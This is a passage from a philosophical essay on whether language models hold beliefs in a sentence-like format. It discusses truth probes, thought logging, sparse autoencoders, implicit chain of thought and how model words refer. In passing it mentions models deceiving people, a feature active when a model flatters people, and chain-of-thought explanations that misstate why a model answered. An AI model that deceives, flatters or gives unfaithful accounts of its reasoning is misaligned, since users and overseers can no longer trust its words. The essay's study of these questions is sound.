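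Ada would not lose her belief about Paris if she saw "capital" misspelled. If a sentence were so garbled that she couldn't read it, she couldn't judge it, but that would be no reason to doubt what she believes. A model might likewise hold a fact firmly and fail to recognise it in garbled text. The probes don't distinguish this from a failure to hold the fact firmly.

### Truth and what a model believes

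Ben believes that whales are fish. A perfect probe for his beliefs would mark "Whales are fish" as true. But researchers train truth probes on statements that people have labelled correctly, so the training favours probes that disagree with the model when it is mistaken. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately start with true beliefs, as the easier case, and hope to extend the method to false ones later.

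*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that reached 94 per cent accuracy from the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that a model that gives a wrong answer may still have determined the truth earlier in its processing. That is possible, and it would make the wrong answer rather like a slip or a lie. But the model could also be described as having information it didn't use. By the condition of use, a state with no effect on the answer is a poor candidate for a belief, so the probe's accuracy can't show which description is right.

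Interventions can help show whether a model uses an internal representation. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in models' activations that seemed to encode truth. Changing the activations along these directions changed the model's verdicts on statements, which is evidence of use in one narrow task. Testing for use more generally is harder because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them. A researcher therefore has to know something about a model's aims before predicting what a change in its beliefs will do.

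Probes may also pick up how likely a statement is to occur, or how well it fits the rest of the text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises this worry about its own probes, which it applied to claims that people of an earlier period believed. A direction that separated what the period believed from what it rejected was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that a model can distinguish what people then believed from what is true. A sententialist would say that the model can use one sentence in more than one role, as Ben does when he supposes for the sake of argument that whales are mammals.

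A probe also can't distinguish the truth from the answer a model's instructions prescribe if it is trained only on cases in which the model gives that answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such a probe can pass the usual checks and then fail on new cases, although another probe could still read the truth from the same activations. Researchers therefore need test cases in which the prescribed answer differs from the truth. One probe's failure is weak evidence that a model no longer represents the truth.

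A belief should also persist when irrelevant information arrives. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a probe's three possible outputs as belief, disbelief and suspension of belief. It then measures how probable each belief remains given each of the other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve. A belief's probability without those other statements predicted only part of its stability. Stability is closer to a role in reasoning than a single mark is, but measuring it this way still assumes that the probe's outputs are the model's beliefs.

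### Logging a system's thoughts

A truth probe classifies only sentences that a researcher supplies. Chalmers wants a more ambitious method, thought logging, which would list a system's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, the judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The attitude matters as much as the content, because representing that a war has started is different from wanting one.

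The sentences in a log of a model's attitudes are the interpreter's, not necessarily the model's. Chalmers says that his project does not require a language of thought. He counts map-like states as attitudes in a broad sense, and even a thermostat's setting as a kind of goal.

The best-known example of reading a whole situation from a network fits a map better than a list of sentences. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that probes could then read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers changed the activation for a square from black to white, the model made moves that suited the altered board, which shows that it was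 using the information. But the probes recovered only the state of each square, which a drawing of the board would also show.

In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues extracted something closer to sentences, using what they call propositional probes. One probe finds names in the activations, such as "Greg", and another finds countries, such as "Italy". A third uses the binding that Feng and Steinhardt had discovered to match each name with its country. The output is a list of propositions, for instance that Greg lives in Italy. The researchers trained the probes on simple, repetitive texts, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

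This method depends on recombinable parts, which also matter for thought logs. Nobody could train a separate probe for every proposition a system might entertain, so a log that can include unexpected thoughts has to build its entries from parts. It can do this only if the system's states have corresponding parts. An open-ended log therefore probably requires structured states, although logging itself does not require inner sentences. Existing probes cover only a few fixed types of statement, and Chalmers notes that there is no obvious way to extend them from belief-like states to goals.

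### Concepts shared between languages

Another method, the sparse autoencoder, needs no list of propositions in advance. It is a second network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. In 2024, Anthropic applied one with 34 million features to its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly.

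In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used related methods on a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to study how it gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the processing was the same in all three. Features for smallness and for opposites activated a feature for largeness, and language-specific features turned this into "large", "grand" or the Chinese word. By changing the corresponding features, the researchers could make the model respond as if it had been given a different adjective, or asked for a synonym instead of an opposite. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high as in a smaller model.

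This resembles Fodor's picture of a common code more than Harman's picture of thinking in the language one speaks, but it is a common stock of *concepts*. Two concepts can be active together without forming a thought. We could not tell from a log containing only "kill" and "humans" whether the system had in mind killing humans or not killing them. Gottlieb and colleagues remark that their view, on which models only associate, fits the study of concepts better than the study of whole propositions. Not every feature stands for a concept, either. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active when the model flattered people, but as Chalmers points out, someone can flatter without having the concept of flattery.

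### States that a model can put into words

A model can report some of its internal states. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. "Global workspace" is a term from the psychology of consciousness for a limited store whose contents are available to many mental processes at once. If language models have such a store, the states in it have something like inferential promiscuity, one of the six marks of a language-like format.

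Being able to put a state into words doesn't make the state a sentence. Ada can describe her mental map of the town in words, but the map isn't made of words. Nor does a state's availability to many other processes show that it is a sentence, since a picture or a map could be just as widely available. To show that a model's state is a sentence, researchers would need to find parts of it that correspond to the words of the model's report of it, and show that changing one part changes the report and the model's other behaviour accordingly.

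Many models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. These steps are certainly sentences, and they can pass the test that Stich set for his imaginary screen. The model's earlier steps are input to its later ones, so altering a step may change the conclusion. When it does, the written sentences are working as premises. But Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that such explanations often misstate why a model gave its answer. In those cases the text resembles sentences on a screen that a surgeon could remove without changing anything else.

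### Reasoning with its steps removed

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained language models to do without written steps. "CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the usual name for written-out reasoning. They first trained a model to write its working before its answer. Then they gradually deleted the working from the training examples, starting at the beginning, and continued training until only the question and answer were left. GPT-2 Small, a small model, learned in this way to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy without writing any working. Ordinary training on questions and answers did not get it beyond four-digit numbers.

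The researchers call this *internalising* the reasoning. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues examined a model trained by this method on four-digit numbers. They found that it was not saying to itself what it used to write, though that is a natural way to picture internalised reasoning.

The sum from Ada's concert hall shows what such a model has to do. To multiply 17 by 21 digit by digit:

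1. The units digit comes from 7 × 1 = 7.
2. The tens digit comes from 7 × 2 and 1 × 1. They add up to 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
3. The hundreds digit comes from 1 × 2 and the 1 carried, which makes 3. The answer is 357.

Each middle digit depends on several pairs of digits, up to four when the numbers have four digits, and on everything carried from earlier. Bai and colleagues found that the model's attention heads collect pairs of digits at one point in the text and retrieve them later when needed. A probe could also read the running total, like the 15 in step 2, from the activations. A model trained only on questions and answers had not learned to track this total. When the researchers gave such a model extra training to predict it, the model also learned to multiply, without seeing written working.

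So the model still produces and uses the intermediate results when the written steps are removed. It is harder to find anything like a sentence. The written steps contained claims, each of which was true or false, whereas the model's internal states hold a set of quantities, each in its place, like the wheel positions in a mechanical calculator. These parts can be recombined, since any digit can take any position, but there is no sign of a predicate, a "not" or an "if". In Cummins's terms, the model *executes* the rule for carrying but does not represent it.

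This evidence comes from one small model doing one task, and arithmetic may need sentences less than other reasoning does. But it shows that a system can start by reasoning in sentences, internalise that reasoning in the engineers' sense, and end up with something in another format. The same could be true of a person who once recited the rules for driving.

### Where a model's words could get their meaning

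Whatever format a model's internal states take, Field's second step, explaining what gives them their meaning, is still needed. The shuffling argument seems to apply especially well to language models, because text consists of relations among words. Models trained on text arrange colour words in much the way that people perceive colours. But if only the arrangement counts, an interpretation that shuffles which colours the words refer to fits it equally well.

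Text does have causes in the world, however, since people wrote "whale" because of whales. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use Kripke's and Putnam's accounts of reference to argue that a model's words may refer even if the model has never seen anything, because it gets them, as people get names, from others who used them to refer. If ants happened to trace somebody's name in the sand, the marks would not refer to anyone, because the ants did not get the name from people who used it.

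Like a two-year-old learning "dog", a model in training picks up a word and adjusts its use when corrected. If reference also requires the intention Kripke described, to use the word for the same thing as the people one learned it from, it is an open question whether a model can have that intention. Words can refer without anything thinking about what they refer to, as the word "whale" does in a printed encyclopedia. So inherited reference gives meaning to the words a model writes, but a further argument is needed to show that the internal states producing those words have meaning too.

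*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the view that a model is like a library or a printing press, and that its text has meaning only because the original authors meant something. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this view can account for much newly generated text but has trouble when a model introduces a new name. Suppose Ada describes the courtyard behind her concert hall, and a model suggests calling it Brindle Court and then uses the name. No author ever used that name for the courtyard. If it refers as soon as the model uses it, the model seems to have acted more like a librarian than a library. A defender of the library view might say that the name refers only once Ada accepts it, so its reference would depend on her intention, not the model's.

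In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask what could connect a language model's internal activations with things in the world. They argue that neither cameras nor a robot body would be necessary or sufficient. Their answer is teleological. After learning to predict text, many models get further training based on people's ratings of their answers, and people prefer correct ones. This training preserves internal states that help to get the facts right, so those states acquire the function of carrying information about the world.

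The problem of what the frog's state represents also arises for language models, because in the training text, facts about whales and what people write about whales mostly go together. A state that helps a model predict the word "mammal" after "whale" may have the function of tracking whales, or only of tracking what people write about them. Training on ratings helps when raters check answers against the world. When they can't check, they reward what sounds right, and the state's function may be only to track that.

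Goldstein and Levinstein don't rely on any one theory. They go through five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

- The state carries information about the world.
- It affects what the system does.
- It enters into recognisable reasoning.
- Its structure matches that of what it represents.
- A process of selection produced it.

Simon Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions of all five theories, citing the Othello experiment for the first and training for the last. Because the argument covers so many theories, rejecting one of them doesn't defeat it. They set aside the views that meaning is basic and that it depends on conscious experience, because it is hard to tell whether a machine has basic meaning or conscious experience.

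Even with a successful theory of this kind, there would be limits to what researchers could learn from activations alone. If Putnam is right about Twin Earth, two identical networks in different surroundings could have states about different liquids. Chalmers suggests that interpreters can either include facts about the surroundings or use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which usually work just as well for predicting behaviour.

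### Looking inside or looking at behaviour

A state may represent something without being a belief, as a fuel gauge's reading does. Goldstein and Levinstein think belief and desire also require stable dispositions to act. A chatbot would have such dispositions if the best explanation of what it writes were that it is promoting goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find models' behaviour in games suggestive but the overall evidence inconclusive. Role-playing is part of the difficulty, because the same model can write as a flat-earther in one conversation and an astronomer in the next.

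Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach the much bolder conclusion that ChatGPT has a complete set of cognitive capacities. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then follow the connections between capacities, for example that a being that answers questions must have some beliefs and aims. They insist that this argument doesn't depend on functionalism, and they deny that studying internal mechanisms can help us discover a model's mental states.

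Their most persuasive arguments are against quick dismissals. Saying that a model is "just" predicting words doesn't show that it does nothing more, in the same way that calling a banknote "just" dyed fibres doesn't show that it isn't money. Absurd mistakes don't rule out a mind either, since small children make plenty of them.

Their starting point is less secure, because "It understands the question" is an observation only if "understands" applies literally, which their opponents deny. Gottlieb and colleagues also warn about drawing conclusions from what a system can do. Seeing requires inferences about shapes and distances, but the visual system makes them, and we wouldn't say that Ada infers anything when she sees a chair. So a model might have an ability that involves inference without the model as a whole inferring anything.

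Herrmann and Levinstein gave a practical reason for looking inside language models, which was that models only produce text and do no long-term planning, so their behaviour offers little evidence. This is out of date because models now use software tools and work through long tasks, which gives an interpreter far more behaviour to explain than in 2024. But when a model may be playing a part or telling people what they want to hear, its behaviour is weakest as evidence and its internal states are most useful. Suppose a model wrote as a flat-earther while its activations still marked the earth as round, and changing that mark changed the routes it planned for ships. Most people would say that the model had not come to believe the earth was flat. They would be using the activations to decide which behaviour to take seriously, after using the planned routes to work out what the activations meant.
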